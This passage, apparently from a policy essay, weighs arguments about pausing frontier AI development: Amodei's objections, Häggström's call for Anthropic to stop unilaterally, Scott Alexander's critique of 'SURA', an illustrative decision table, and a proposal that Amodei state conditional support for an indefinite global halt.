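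thezvi argues that developers' employees will probably lose influence over time, and that a world which waits until it needs to slow down will have no time left to prepare. An AI system that does most of the research could not threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

Anthropic replies that an earlier pause would have achieved little. Amodei compares aligning the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by doing experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use extra time for:

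- better day-to-day operations at the companies;
- alignment research;
- interpretability research;
- more testing of models.

Amodei is persuasive about alignment research. Some researchers also now work much faster with AI agents, so they could do more with six extra months today than with a year in 2023. But much of the preparation for a halt never depended on capable models. In 2023, governments could have started to register chips, design monitoring equipment and negotiate with China. If they had, on MIRI's estimate, even chips with strong built-in monitoring might have been ready, or nearly ready, by the end of 2026.

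His argument is therefore a good reason not to have paused in 2023, but a poor one for delaying the preparations.

### The case for stopping now

Some critics think the time for preparation has passed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h. After the November essay he changed the figure to 85 km/h, since Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only 84 days over six generations of models.

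The comparison answers the request for proof, because a driver who waits to see the edge before braking may see it too late. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the signs of a pessimistic world might be sudden and hard to spot. But a driver is safe after stopping, while Anthropic would still share the danger if its rivals continued. Häggström thinks this doesn't change the company's duty. He writes that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it.

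Soares makes a different comparison, to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. His argument puts the burden of proof on the developers and mainly concerns what society as a whole should do. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would likewise stop everyone together, while Häggström asks Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does.

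Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A for a worldwide slowdown, opposes Häggström's approach. He calls it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and applies the term to companies, their employees and whole countries. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and a good outcome would then depend largely on having people who care about alignment at the companies that build advanced AI. He argues that if they all leave, they slightly improve the chance of a pause but greatly reduce the chance of a good outcome without one.

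thezvi answers that people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone, and that resigning in public clearly does raise awareness. Jacob Coxon's resignation supports him. Noahpinion, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, describes Barack Obama urging Democrats to focus on AI risk soon afterwards. But the blog also names several researchers who had resigned over safety since 2023 to much less effect, and cannot say why Coxon's case was different. The Hugging Face attack may have prepared the public to listen.

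Alexander's fallback is worth protecting only if alignment can be solved. The table below gives an invented example in which stopping makes a worldwide halt more likely but leaves less careful people to build advanced AI if no halt happens. The example assumes that a halt, once agreed, lasts.

| | Anthropic continues | Anthropic stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worldwide halt | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of success without a halt, if alignment is solvable | 40% | 30% |
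| Chance of avoiding catastrophe, if alignment is solvable | 46% | 40.5% |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe, if alignment is unsolvable | 10% | 15% |

With these numbers, Anthropic does better to continue until it thinks there is a 52% chance that alignment is unsolvable, and to stop after that. If stopping did not make a halt more likely, it would never be the better choice. Alexander and his critics therefore disagree about how hard alignment is and how much attention a company would attract by stopping. In the pessimistic scenario, only the second question matters, because there is no fallback left to protect.

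### A conditional statement of support

Anthropic could help prepare for a halt without stopping first. According to thezvi, Alexander asked Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei thinks even this would be bad, thezvi wants him to say so and defend that view.

In June, Anthropic moved partway toward supporting a halt when it said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But an expectation is weaker than a promise, and a temporary pause is not enough if alignment is unsolvable. Amodei's November essay then made it unclear whether he would want even a temporary pause that everyone joined.

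If he said clearly whether he supports an indefinite pause that includes China, governments would know which of his objections matters most. If he supports one, his main concern is that others would continue, and governments could address that with a treaty and inspections. If he opposes even that, Anthropic considers the benefits of AI worth the risk, and governments could stop counting on its support until it changes its mind about whether AI can be made safe.

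Similar statements from several leaders could make a joint stop more likely. In the game, when the risk of catastrophe was 10%, a company that thought each of its four rivals was 80% likely to stop was not quite confident enough to stop too. If public statements raised that 80% to 90%, the chance that all four rivals stop would rise from 41% to 66%, and the company would do better to stop as well.

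Amodei would risk little by making a statement, so rivals might dismiss it as empty talk. They would find it harder to dismiss if he named the companies and countries that had to take part, the checks he would accept from embedded evaluators, and the conditions for resuming, which Favaro and Clark had already identified as necessary. He would also need legal advice, because the subscribers suing Anthropic and its rivals already cite public statements of support as evidence.
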